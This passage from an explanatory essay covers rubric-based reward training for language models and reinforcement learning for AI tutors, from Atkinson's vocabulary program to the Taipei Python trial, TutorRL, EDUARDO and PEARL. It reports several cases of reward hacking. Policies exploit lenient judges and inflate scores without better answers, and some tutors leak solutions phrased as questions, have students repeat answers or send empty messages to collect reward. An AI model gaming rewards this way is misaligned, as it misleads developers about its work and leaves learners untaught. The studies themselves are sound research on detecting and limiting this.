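Breaking "a good answer" into specific criteria clearly helped. However, HealthBench also grades by rubric, so models that have learned to satisfy rubrics have an advantage. In the main comparison, the same judge model was also used to both train and grade the systems. The results on a multiple-choice science test are better evidence, as rubric training improved scores by up to 7% relative to training on the judge's plain rating. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which using checkable rewards for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended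 ones beat using either alone.

Model judges have the same weakness as reward models. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Noise averages out over many replies, but bias doesn't. If a judge is biased toward long replies, for example, training can increase the score by making replies longer without improving them.

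In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by training a language model with either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria for which the model had just started getting credit and asked three frontier models from different companies whether the credit was deserved. They counted it as undeserved only if all three rejected it. With the weak judge, the undeserved share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Often a criterion had two requirements and the judge gave credit when the model met only one. With the strong judge, the undeserved share was between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

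A better judge therefore helps a lot with this problem, but it can't fix the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's replies from before and after it was trained with the strong judge. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it, who were asked which reply was better overall, preferred the original. The trained model's replies were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded including particular content, which led to longer replies that made more claims. The judges without rubrics were also language models, so their preference doesn't settle which replies were better, but a loss of accuracy in medical advice is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

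The most detailed recent curves come from Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained a language model on medical rubrics with a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much graded the model's replies to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the cheap judge's score kept climbing to 72%. Yang and colleagues note that if the cheap judge were only too generous by a fixed amount, its curve would be higher, but the two curves would still rise and fall together. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

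Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. In science, this raised the stronger judge's average score over the last 200 steps from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%. The score still fell by at least 16 points from its peak, so the method slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair defective rubrics before training begins, and the two methods could be combined.

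### Are open-ended tasks falling behind?

If rewards for open-ended work are this fragile, models might improve faster on tasks with checkable answers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) believe this is happening and describe a "growing chasm" between performance on the two kinds of task.

Part of their evidence is an experiment they helped to run. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. When automated reviewers criticized the research design,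 the agents tended to add caveats and carry on. Rerunning one of the projects with a different model produced similar failures.

In a November update, the evaluation nonprofit METR also reported weaknesses in models' judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, but its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

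These results show that models are worse at open-ended work, but not that the gap is growing. Todd (2026) makes this objection in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress* and gives examples of rapid improvement. On a benchmark that compares models' scores for philosophical and other conceptual arguments with experts' scores, models have improved steadily for three years. If the trend continues, they will match the experts in the first half of 2028. On a set of realistic legal tasks, the best result rose from none completed in March 2026 to about 16% in November. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, but still expects them to improve quickly.

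Todd seems to be right that the evidence for a *growing* gap is thin. Kirgis and colleagues studied two papers at one point in time, and their graders knew that AI had written the submissions. Showing that the gap is widening would require tracking both kinds of task on a common scale over several years. But Todd's examples are all tasks that can be scored, so they can't show how models are doing on tasks that nobody has found a way to score.

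Todd also argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, and that the standard training methods still work on tasks that are harder to check, but more slowly. This weakens Li's contrast between objectives with a standard answer and those without. For many tasks, the practical question is how much a good judgement costs, and that cost is falling as model judges improve.

### What a rater can't see

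The quality of the judge matters most when the judge can see everything relevant. An expert scoring a philosophical argument can read the whole argument. Someone comparing two explanations of how to add ½ and ⅓ can tell whether they are correct, clear and friendly. But the rater can't tell whether the pupil will be able to add fractions unaided next month, because that depends on the pupil and hasn't happened yet.

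The pupil can't tell whether an explanation has worked either. A pupil who has just followed a clear explanation may sincerely report having understood it, and still be unable to repeat the method a week later. Asking more pupils would give a more precise estimate of how many *feel* they have understood, and a stricter judge would check more carefully that the explanation mentions common denominators, but neither would show whether pupils can repeat the method a week later.

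Experienced teachers can make an informed guess about what pupils will remember, and a reward model could learn to imitate their guesses. But the school would have to test the pupils a month later to find out whether the guesses were accurate, and it could then train the tutor on the test results instead of the guesses.

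## Rewarding what students learn

Training a tutor on later test results is an old idea. In 1960 Ronald Howard, a pioneer of the mathematics behind reinforcement learning, published a two-page article suggesting that computers could choose the order of instruction for each student. His doctoral student Richard Smallwood developed a teaching machine of this kind and had tried it on students by 1962. Smallwood's student Edward Sondik then worked out a general theory of planning when the state is hidden, which became part of the standard mathematics for such problems. Sondik wrote that Smallwood's results on teaching had prompted the work.

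In 1972 the psychologist Richard Atkinson listed what a theory of instruction would need: a model of how students learn, a set of permitted teaching actions, a statement of the objectives, and a scale for comparing the costs of teaching with the value of what students learn. These are roughly the parts of a reinforcement learning problem, with the scale supplying the reward.

Atkinson tried this on German vocabulary. In the model, a student has either not learned a word, learned it temporarily or learned it permanently. The program's reward was one point for each permanently learned word, which a delayed test could measure because students would have forgotten the temporary ones by then. The best schedule was too hard to compute, so at each step the program picked the word that one more showing was most likely to make permanent. Compared with students who got words in random order, students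 who chose their own words did 53% better and students taught by the program did 108% better.

The method worked here even though the outcome was hidden and came late. But vocabulary is a convenient subject, because learning the German for "chair" hardly affects whether a student can learn the German for "table", and a delayed vocabulary test is easy to give and mark.

### Estimating what a student knows

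The best-known way to estimate a student's hidden state is *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in the 1990s. For each skill, the program stores the probability that the student has learned it. It also needs a slip rate (how often students who know the skill answer wrongly), a guess rate (how often students who don't know it answer correctly) and a learning rate (how often one exercise teaches the skill to a student who lacked it).

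Suppose there is a 0.4 probability that a pupil can add fractions, with a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2. Out of 100 such pupils, 40 know the skill, and 36 of them answer the next question correctly. Of the 60 who don't know it, 12 guess correctly. So if the pupil answers correctly, the new estimate is 36/48, or 0.75. The pupil may also have learned something from the exercise. With a learning rate of 0.15, the estimate becomes:

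0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.7875

A wrong answer would instead have lowered the estimate to 4/52, or about 0.08, and the learning step would have raised it to 0.22. A second correct answer raises the estimate from 0.7875 to just over 0.95, the level at which tutoring programs typically count a skill as mastered and move on.

These estimates are sensitive to the settings. If hints let pupils who don't know the skill answer correctly 40% of the time, it takes four correct answers in a row to reach a 95% probability that a pupil knows it. A program set to 20% would move on after two, when the probability is only about 84%. A pupil who isn't learning from the exercises, on the other hand, may never reach the threshold, so the program keeps setting more of them. Researchers call this *wheel-spinning*, and some have built detectors for it so that a teacher can step in.

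The basic version also has no forgetting. Once a pupil has learned a skill, the model assumes the pupil will always know it.

### What counts as success

A designer could use these estimates to reward a tutor in several ways. The tutor could earn a point for each skill the pupil has an estimated 95% chance of having mastered, for each skill the pupil actually knows at the end of the lesson, or for each skill the pupil still has at a delayed test. All three seem to reward learning, but they lead to different teaching.

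Suppose there is time for one more exercise, with the same settings as before. The estimate is 0.94 for adding fractions and 0.40 for multiplying them. If the tutor is rewarded when an estimate reaches 0.95, it should set another addition exercise. The pupil has an 86% chance of answering correctly, which would raise the addition estimate past 0.95. A correct answer on multiplication would raise that estimate only to 0.79.

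A tutor rewarded for what the pupil actually knows should set multiplication. A multiplication exercise has a 9% chance (0.6 × 0.15) of teaching the pupil something new, compared with 0.9% (0.06 × 0.15) for an addition exercise. Rewarding the tutor's confidence has led it to set addition, which the pupil almost certainly knows already, because the tutor can become more confident without teaching anything.

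A delayed test changes the choice again. Suppose a pupil learned the German word *Hund* this morning but will probably forget it within a month, and doesn't know *Katze* at all. Practising *Hund* has a 30% chance of making it permanent. Practising *Katze* has a 50% chance of teaching it temporarily and a 10% chance of teaching it permanently. For a test this afternoon, the tutor should choose *Katze*, which adds 0.6 of a word on average, while *Hund* adds nothing. For a test next month, it should choose *Hund*, which adds 0.3 of a word compared with 0.1 for *Katze*. A school that tests at the end of every lesson because it's easier would train its tutor to neglect review.

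*PedagoReLearn* (Hallmark, 2026) simulated a tutor with this kind of short-term reward. The tutor could teach, quiz or review, and its simulated students never forgot anything. It earned 1 point for each correct quiz answer and 500 once a student had mastered all the material. It lost 1 point per step and 0.2 for each wrong answer. After training, it chose quizzes 36% to 39% of the time and review about 30%, compared with 33.3% each for an even split.

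That is a slight shift, and no real learners took part. The trained tutor also needed only 25 or 26 steps to reach mastery, against 37.33 for both a fixed routine and random choices. But random choices should have produced varying results, and the reported ones didn't vary, so the saving in steps is hard to trust. The simulated learners also couldn't forget, so reviewing old material had no lasting benefit, and no amount of training could have taught the tutor to use review for that purpose.

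Real tutors can have this problem too. In 2000, Joseph Beck and colleagues trained an arithmetic tutor to reduce the time pupils spent on each problem. It succeeded, but a tutor can reduce that time by choosing quick problems, whether or not they teach anything.

### Predicting results from old data

A bad policy wastes students' lessons, so researchers try to predict how well a policy will work before using it. They call this *off-policy evaluation*, because the data come from students who were taught under a different policy. The most direct method is *importance sampling*. When a program chooses students' activities at random, some students will happen to receive exactly the activities the new policy would have chosen. Researchers use those students' test scores to estimate how well the new policy works.

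Finding enough of these students is difficult. Suppose a tutor randomly chooses ten times between showing a worked example and setting a problem. The chance that all ten choices match a given policy is (1/2)¹⁰, so only about 1 student in 1,024 matches. The method gives each match a weight of 1,024 and excludes everyone else. The estimate is correct on average, without any assumptions about how students learn, but with 5,000 students it would depend on about five people. With twenty decisions, only about one student in a million would match. The method is more practical for short sequences with many participants, and Travis Mandel and colleagues used it in 2014 to choose a policy for an online fractions game.

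The main alternative is to fit a model of learning to old data and try the new policy on simulated students. This requires much less data, but the prediction can be badly wrong if the model is inaccurate.

One research team ran two experiments with a program that taught fractions to fourth and fifth graders. Before the first experiment, the team tested its policies on a single model of student learning. The model's predictions were too optimistic, and the experiment, with over 300 pupils, found no significant differences between the policies.

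For the second experiment, the team used several models fitted to data from more than 1,300 pupils. The team chose a policy that set the quickest exercises first and skipped any whose skills the pupil had, according to knowledge tracing, probably mastered. The models predicted that this would raise scores on a 16-point test by between 0.3 and 2.2 points, and most predicted at least 1 point. In a trial with 220 pupils, the group taught with the new policy averaged 7.97 and the comparison group averaged 8.12. The new policy's group had improved slightly more since a pretest, but the difference was not statistically significant.

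Afterwards, the team found that all the models relied on the same false assumption, that each exercise would take as long as it had in the old data. Earlier pupils had typically reached the quick exercises after a lot of practice, which was probably part of why they finished them quickly. Pupils who got these exercises first took much longer. The new pupils also differed from those in the old data. Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence if they all rest on the same assumption.

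### Trials with real students

By the end of 2018, researchers had published at least 41 controlled experiments, in 34 papers, that compared teaching policies learned from data with other ways of sequencing instruction. In a little over half of them, a learned policy did significantly better than every alternative. The results depended heavily on what the tutor was choosing.

| What the tutor chose | Results |
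|---|---|
| The next flashcard | 11 clear wins in 14 experiments |
| The next example of an unfamiliar concept | Mostly wins, though sometimes over only some of the alternatives |
| The type of activity, such as a worked example or a problem | 4 clear wins in 10, and 4 more where only weaker students benefited |
| The next exercise or topic, where topics build on one another | No clear wins |

Nearly all of these experiments aimed to help students learn more, or learn the same material faster, so disagreement about the objective can't explain why the experiments with flashcards went well and those with sequences of mathematics topics didn't. More likely, researchers could model the hidden state much better for flashcards. Psychologists have studied forgetting since the 1880s, and a flashcard program can treat each word separately. The two flashcard experiments that found no difference both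 used a model without forgetting. In the only flashcard experiment where the learned policy did worse, the better policy was based on memory research, and its settings had not been fitted to data.

Psychologists have also found that beginners tend to learn more from worked examples and experts more from solving problems, so a tutor has a reason to switch from examples to problems as a student improves. There is no comparable general rule for mathematics topics that build on one another. A student's chance of learning from the next exercise may depend on everything the student has done so far, and estimating that dependence can take far more data than a typical study collects.

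The flashcard experiments also had favourable conditions. Students were usually new to the material and often saw it only in a laboratory session, so nothing they did elsewhere interfered. The learned policy clearly did better in only three of the 15 classroom experiments, and in another four it helped only the weaker students.

Many of the successes were also measured against weak baselines. Riedmann, D'Eramo and Lugrin (2025) report in *Real-World Testing Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Education* that 71% of the successes came from comparisons with random sequences or other learned policies with no good track record. Among experiments that found no significant benefit, 35% used such baselines. A random order is not always bad, since shuffling flashcards spaces out the repetitions fairly well. But a school choosing software needs to know whether it works better than a sensible curriculum.

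A survey that Riedmann and colleagues cite found that 37 of 80 publications on reinforcement learning in education relied on existing datasets or simulations. Their own experiment used a reading app with 56 primary school pupils over five weeks. When a child made a mistake, a cartoon owl gave encouragement, a hint or the solution. A reinforcement learning program chose the owl's response for one group, while the other group got responses in an order that educational psychologists had designed. Both groups' reading improved significantly, with no significant difference between them, and motivation fell in both.

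This is a fairer comparison than an owl that responded at random would have been, but the trial was small. With 28 children in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.75 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the children's scores are) or more. That would be a very large benefit from changing how an owl responds to mistakes, so the result doesn't rule out a smaller, worthwhile benefit.

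### The Taipei trial

Later results have also been mixed. Chung, Zhang and colleagues, in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), list a trial with 265 second-grade pupils in which a tutor that chose exercises by recent progress beat an expert's sequence. In another trial they list, with 212 undergraduates, deep reinforcement learning did no better than giving problems in order of increasing difficulty. In a third, with 3,602 middle-school pupils, a learned policy did no better than random choices.

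Their own trial was a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools in the first half of 2025. All the students had the same video lessons, the same bank of practice problems and the same chatbot, which was instructed not to give away answers. The researchers randomly assigned each student either to a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard or to a program that chose the difficulty of each problem. This tested the order of the problems separately from the rest of the software. Students usually had to solve 15 problems per module, including at least two at each of the three harder levels, and had to solve each one before getting the next.

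#### How the tutor chose problems

Basic knowledge tracing would have worked badly here. Students rarely got a program right on the first try, often because of a small typing error, and everyone who continued eventually got it right. So Chung and colleagues counted meaningful attempts instead, using a language model to compare successive versions of each student's code and ignore changes that only fixed typos or formatting. The number of meaningful attempts explained 14% of the variation in students' learning outcomes, compared with 8% for the raw number of submissions.

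The hidden state is the effort, E, that a student currently needs, measured roughly in attempts. It falls with practice toward a minimum, m, at a speed, τ, that differs between students. After a problem of difficulty a, from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard, the new effort is:

E′ = m + (E − m) × exp(−τ(1.2 + a))

For a student with E = 6, m = 2 and τ = 0.2, an easy problem would lower the effort to about 5.1, and a very hard one to about 3.7. So in this model, harder problems teach more.

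The tutor keeps a list of possible combinations of E, m and τ, based on earlier students, and gives each one a probability. A separate model sets the starting probabilities by using the student's previous work to predict whether the student is a fast or slow learner. After each problem, the tutor raises the probability of the combinations that best predicted the number of attempts. To choose each problem, it simulates 50 possible ten-problem futures for each difficulty level and picks the level with the highest average reward.

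In these simulations, the tutor was rewarded for matching each problem's difficulty to the student's estimated skill, not for how much the student learned. The researchers drew on the *zone of proximal development*, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for tasks just beyond what a learner can do alone. The right level depended on how much of the possible improvement in effort the student still had to make, a share that started at 1 in each module. It was easy until the share fell to 0.6, medium until 0.4, hard until 0.2 and very hard after that. The tutor earned 1 point for choosing the right level and lost 0.25 for each level it was off. The researchers set these thresholds by hand, using data from a pilot course with 52 students.

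The final exam score would have been a more direct reward. But each student takes the exam once, after roughly 150 practice problems, so the score gives little information about which choices helped. Importance sampling would not have worked either, because with four levels and 15 problems, a random sequence matches a given one about once in a billion tries.

In the researchers' simulations, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to exploit the hand-made reward by always setting the hardest problems, probably because of the assumption that harder problems teach more. For the student above, less than 0.2 of the possible improvement would remain after two very hard problems, and "very hard" would count as the right level from then on. The researchers fixed this with a stronger penalty for setting hard problems too early. The tutor in the schools used the planner described above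 rather than this algorithm.

#### Results

At the end of the course, students took a two-hour handwritten exam without devices, and external graders marked it. Chung and colleagues analysed 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. Students given adaptive problems scored about 35.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 31.8 for those given a fixed sequence. The gain was 0.156 standard deviations, or 0.150 after adjusting for students' backgrounds and schools, and both figures were statistically significant.

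The analysis left out 94 students who didn't take the exam, 29 whom the researchers had flagged for cheating, and 154 final-year students. The researchers' preregistered plan covered the first two exclusions. They dropped the final-year students because their course was shortened and, after technical delays, they had adaptive problems for only about half of it. This is reasonable, since a tutor can't help students who aren't using it. Still, including the final-year students lowers the gain to about 0.115 standard deviations, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. The result is promising, but another trial should confirm it before schools rely on it.

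Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing (0.008). The gain was also larger at less selective schools (0.173) than at more selective ones (0.039). Neither difference between groups was statistically significant, so it's too early to conclude that adaptive sequencing narrows the gap between stronger and weaker students.

Chung and colleagues translate the overall gain of 0.15 standard deviations into "6-9 months of schooling". They use an estimate that students in high-performing school systems improve by 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations per school year, which makes the gain worth between half and three quarters of a year. But this estimate comes from broad comparisons across countries, not from programming courses. Beginners could easily improve by more than 0.15 standard deviations on a Python exam after a few weeks of ordinary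 lessons. Angel Chung told The Hechinger Report, an American education news outlet, that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". The difference of 3.6 exam points is less impressive but easier to interpret.

#### Why did the students do better?

The adaptive group spent about an hour practising on each module, compared with half an hour or less for the other group, according to The Hechinger Report. Over ten modules, that is at least five extra hours. Both groups completed almost the same number of problems, so the extra time went into working longer on each one. In a statistical analysis, Chung and colleagues attributed nearly all of the gain to this extra time and the additional attempts.

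That analysis can't prove that the extra effort caused the gain, because the researchers didn't randomly assign how long students worked. They calculate that a moderately strong unmeasured influence on both effort and exam scores could explain the link. If effort was the cause, the tutor achieved the gain without being rewarded for keeping students on the platform. Students worked longer as a side effect of getting suitable problems, and the unaided exam gave the researchers a separate check on whether that time was useful.

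It is less clear that the problems had to be suitable rather than just harder. The adaptive group got harder problems on average, and these take longer. In the researchers' simulations, the adaptive tutor's problems had an average difficulty of 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 3, while a fixed sequence, with nine easy problems out of 15, averaged 0.8.

Chung and colleagues argue against this explanation with data from 28 students in the pilot, where a program chose difficulty at random. Average difficulty had no statistically significant effect on exam scores. But the estimate, a gain of 0.42 standard deviations for each extra level of difficulty with a standard error of 0.36, is compatible both with no effect and with one much bigger than the gain in the main trial. The pilot data also suggested that harder problems helped mainly students who already knew Python, which would count against the explanation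 because beginners gained most in the main trial. Neither pilot finding is reliable with so few students.

The trial also doesn't show that the tutor needed to plan ahead. In simulations, the planner earned an average reward of 0.942 per problem, compared with 0.931 for a simpler program that considered only the next problem and 0.578 for the fixed sequence. Nearly all the benefit in these simulations came from adapting to the student, but the researchers had designed the reward themselves, and the simulated students behaved as the planner assumed.

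The students had also volunteered for an optional course that could strengthen their university applications, and many had highly educated parents. With the same tutor, less motivated students may give up on a problem instead of struggling with it for three more minutes. The exam came shortly after the last module, so it didn't measure what students would remember the following year. Testing students again later could show whether the gain lasts. Adding a third group with a fixed sequence that becomes difficult sooner could show whether the gain depends on adapting to each student.

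## Training language models to teach instead of answering

In the Taipei trial, a reinforcement learning algorithm chose the practice problems, and every student discussed them with the same chatbot. A developer could also use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot itself to give help that students learn from. But help that gets a student through a problem can reduce how much the student learns from it. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who studied tutoring software, explored this trade-off in 2007 as the *assistance dilemma*. Students get stuck if they have too little help, but they learn nothing if the tutor helps so much that it does the work for them.

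Ordinary chatbots tend to give away too much of the answer. RLHF usually rewards a single reply for how helpful it looks right away, but a good hint may only help several messages later.

### What students can do once the help is gone

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. The students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023 (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). One group practised with only their notes and textbook. Another used GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4. A third used GPT Tutor, a version that drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

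*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the trial's working paper, reports that GPT Base improved practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. After losing access to the AI, the GPT Base students did 17% worse than students who had never had it. GPT Tutor mostly prevented this harm.

Practice scores would therefore have been a bad reward. Students using GPT Base scored well above the textbook group in practice but below it afterwards. Practice scores also exaggerate the benefit of GPT Tutor, whose students did more than twice as well as the textbook group in practice but, at best, about as well afterwards. Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a "crutch". The results fit that explanation, but GPT Tutor also had the teachers' input, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the difference came from withholding answers.

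Three later trials compared finished tutoring products with other kinds of help. None tested reinforcement learning, but they are useful for deciding what a reward should measure.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When pupils got a question wrong on Eedi, a mathematics platform, they received a pre-written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat in which Google's LearnLM model drafted the messages and a human tutor checked them.

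| Help after a wrong answer | Same question, second try | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% correct | 56.2% correct |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Students with human tutors outperformed those given hints by about 26 percentage points on the second try, but by only 4.5 points on the next topic. Some drop is expected because the next topic is new, but some of the second-try success may also have been short-lived. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over the human tutors is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4.

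*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. In randomly chosen grades, pupils in remedial mathematics sessions practised on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what Oreopoulos and Low would expect from Khan Academy without AI. One likely reason is that pupils seldom used the tutor. The median pupil messaged Khanmigo on a third of practice days, and in only 17% of exercise sessions where they made a mistake.

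*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested a practice platform called NUMI with more than 6,000 pupils in the same district. The study randomly varied whether pupils had AI help and whether they had to master an exercise before moving on. Pupils with AI recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts, but they worked more slowly and reached fewer questions. On a test one week later, combining AI with the mastery rule gave the most encouraging result, but the gain was only marginally significant and mostly on material the pupils had practised.

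### TutorRL: retesting the same problem

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used reinforcement learning to train a small language model as a mathematics tutor. Later work calls the system TutorRL. Its student was another language model, and each round of training went like this:

1. The student gets a problem that it usually fails, or solves at most 60% of the time.
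2. The tutor and student exchange up to 16 messages.
3. The student answers the same problem several times, with the whole dialogue still in view. The share of correct answers is s.
4. Judge models check whether the tutor gave away the solution and whether its help was appropriate. If any judge objects, the tutor loses a penalty, λ.

The reward is s for a dialogue that the judges accept, and s − λ for one that they reject.

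Suppose that stating the solution would bring s to 0.9, while good hints would bring it to 0.6. With no penalty, telling earns more reward. With a penalty of λ = 0.5, telling earns 0.4 and hinting earns 0.6, so the tutor should hint. But with a weaker student, hints might bring s to only 0.3, and telling would again earn more under the same penalty. The right λ depends on how much more telling helps than hinting, which differs between students and problems.

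The results show how strong the incentive to tell is.

| Version of the tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Dialogues that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Training the tutor only for the student's success tripled the share of dialogues in which it gave away the solution. Some tutors trained with low penalties also gave the answer in the form of a question, such as "2+3=?".

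Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe a trade-off between the student's success and good teaching, but the table can't show how much less students learned from the stricter tutors. A student who sees the answer can succeed by copying it, so part of the 15-point difference between the loosest and strictest trained tutors may come from copying. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a delayed test on new problems would measure learning better, and that they did not test their tutor with real students.

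### EDUARDO: a new problem, without the tutor's words

In October 2026, a team including two of TutorRL's developers changed the test itself. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, call their method EDUARDO. It has five steps:

1. **A matched pair of problems.** A language model rewrites each problem with new numbers or a new story, keeping the method of solution. For example, one problem asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53. Its partner asks the same about 34,034, where the answer is 50.
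2. **A test before teaching.** The student model tries the partner problem 16 times. The share of correct answers is its starting score.
3. **The lesson.** The tutor discusses the original problem with the student. It doesn't get the reference solution, so it has to solve the problem as well as teach it.
4. **A test after teaching.** The student tries the partner problem another 16 times. It can see its own messages from the lesson, but the word "(hidden)" replaces everything the tutor wrote.
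5. **Two pass-or-fail gates.** A judge model checks that what the tutor said was correct and that it did not hand over the solution. If the dialogue fails either gate, the reward is −0.2, however much the student improved.

For a dialogue that passes both gates, the reward starts from the *normalised gain*, the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

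A student who goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has gained 0.3 out of a possible 0.6, which counts as a gain of 0.5. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 also counts as 0.5. Without this adjustment, a tutor could earn little reward for helping a student who was already fairly good at a problem. If the student gets worse, the reward is negative and equal in size to the drop in score. Long messages and long hidden reasoning by the tutor reduce a positive reward.

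A tutor fails the gate against handing over solutions if it names the key method before the student has attempted anything, even if it phrases the method as a question. For example, a tutor that asks "What do you get when you factor out x?" fails because it has told the student to factor out x.

The gates are still needed when the tutor's words are hidden, because the student's words remain. During development, some tutors stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it, so that it appeared in the part of the dialogue the student would see later. Others sent messages with no content and received the reward for progress the student made alone.

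### What the measured gain misses

To find out what each part contributed, Macina and colleagues trained versions of a small tutor, each with one part missing. They also had each tutor write the teacher's next message in dialogues where human teachers had tutored a language model playing the student. A separate model scored each message against the one the human teacher had written.

| Version | Measured gain | Dialogues that handed over the solution | Replies scored above the human teacher's |
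|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | +0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No gates | +0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tutor's words left visible | +0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |
| Test on the original problem | +0.23 | 47% | 56% |

The 13% is unreliable because that tutor often ran out of space while reasoning and sent an empty message, which can't give anything away.

Removing the gates raised the rate of handing over solutions from 31% to 61% but barely changed the measured gain. The 95% intervals around the gains extend about 0.04 either way, so all four gains could easily be equal. A developer who measured only student improvement would have had no reason to prefer the tutor that gave away fewer solutions. Macina and colleagues trained each version only once and at one size, so the exact percentages may not replicate, but the gap between them is large.

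In this simulation, handing over the solution did no measurable harm, so the student's scores alone don't support the judgement about good teaching built into the gates. The reason to forbid handing over solutions has to come from other evidence, such as the Turkish trial or research on how people learn.

That research doesn't always support holding back, since beginners benefit from worked examples. EDUARDO's instructions partly allow for this by letting the tutor demonstrate the idea on a different example if the student has genuinely tried and can't begin. But the gate applies the same rule to every student, so the tutor can't use its reward to learn when an exception would help.

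The measured rate of giving the solution away also depends on who decides what counts as doing so. In the TutorRL study, the untrained model gave the solution away in 29.3% of dialogues. When Macina and colleagues tested the same model with a different judge and set-up, the figure was 93%. Comparisons between versions within a study are more trustworthy than the percentages themselves.

Training raised the measured gain of the largest tutor, which had 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), from 0.22 to 0.29, but left the rate at which it handed over solutions at 9%. The tutor's style changed much more. In simulated lessons based on real ones, requests that the student justify an answer rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of the tutor's teaching moves, while explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9% and supplying answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%.

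The share of moves in which the tutor assigned independent work also fell to 0% with training. Good teachers gradually withdraw their help so that pupils learn to manage without it, but the benefit appears over several problems, and each EDUARDO lesson covers only one. Similarly, the simulated tutor never learned the value of review because its students couldn't forget. Macina and colleagues could train on a series of problems instead, with the test at the end, but each reward would then depend on many more choices, and the tutor would need more lessons to learn which choices had helped.

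Some of the improvement may not require training. In the same simulated lessons, Macina and colleagues scored how far each tutor pushed students to reason rigorously, on a scale from 0 to 1. With ordinary instructions, EDUARDO scored 0.44 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.48. When the instructions included the marking criteria, EDUARDO scored 0.67 and Claude 0.92. Tutors don't usually see the criteria they are marked on, but a school can also write down what it wants from a tutor. EDUARDO's clearer advantage is efficiency. It used less than half as much hidden reasoning as Claude with ordinary instructions, and about a sixth as much with the criteria.

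### PEARL: grading the teaching

Another approach is to reward the tutor for how well it teaches, without testing the student. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to score complete dialogues on eight qualities: accuracy, not leaking the answer, completeness, keeping the mental load manageable, guiding by questions, encouraging students to reflect on their own thinking, adapting to the student, and emotional support. Developers use the same kind of rubric reward for medical advice, but here the criteria are principles of teaching.

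Adding up eight scores raises the same problem of scale that led one simulated Python tutor to give so much encouragement. To avoid this, PEARL compares several dialogues about the same exercise. For each quality, it takes how far a dialogue's score is above or below the average and divides that by how much the scores vary. It then averages the eight results with equal weight.

This prevents the quality whose scores vary most from dominating the reward, but it also imposes a trade-off between qualities. Suppose half the dialogues score 0.1 for accuracy and half score 0.9, while for emotional support half score 0.7 and half score 0.9. Moving from the lower half to the upper half earns the same reward for either quality, although the difference in accuracy is four times as large. Someone who cares mainly about accuracy would have to change the weights.

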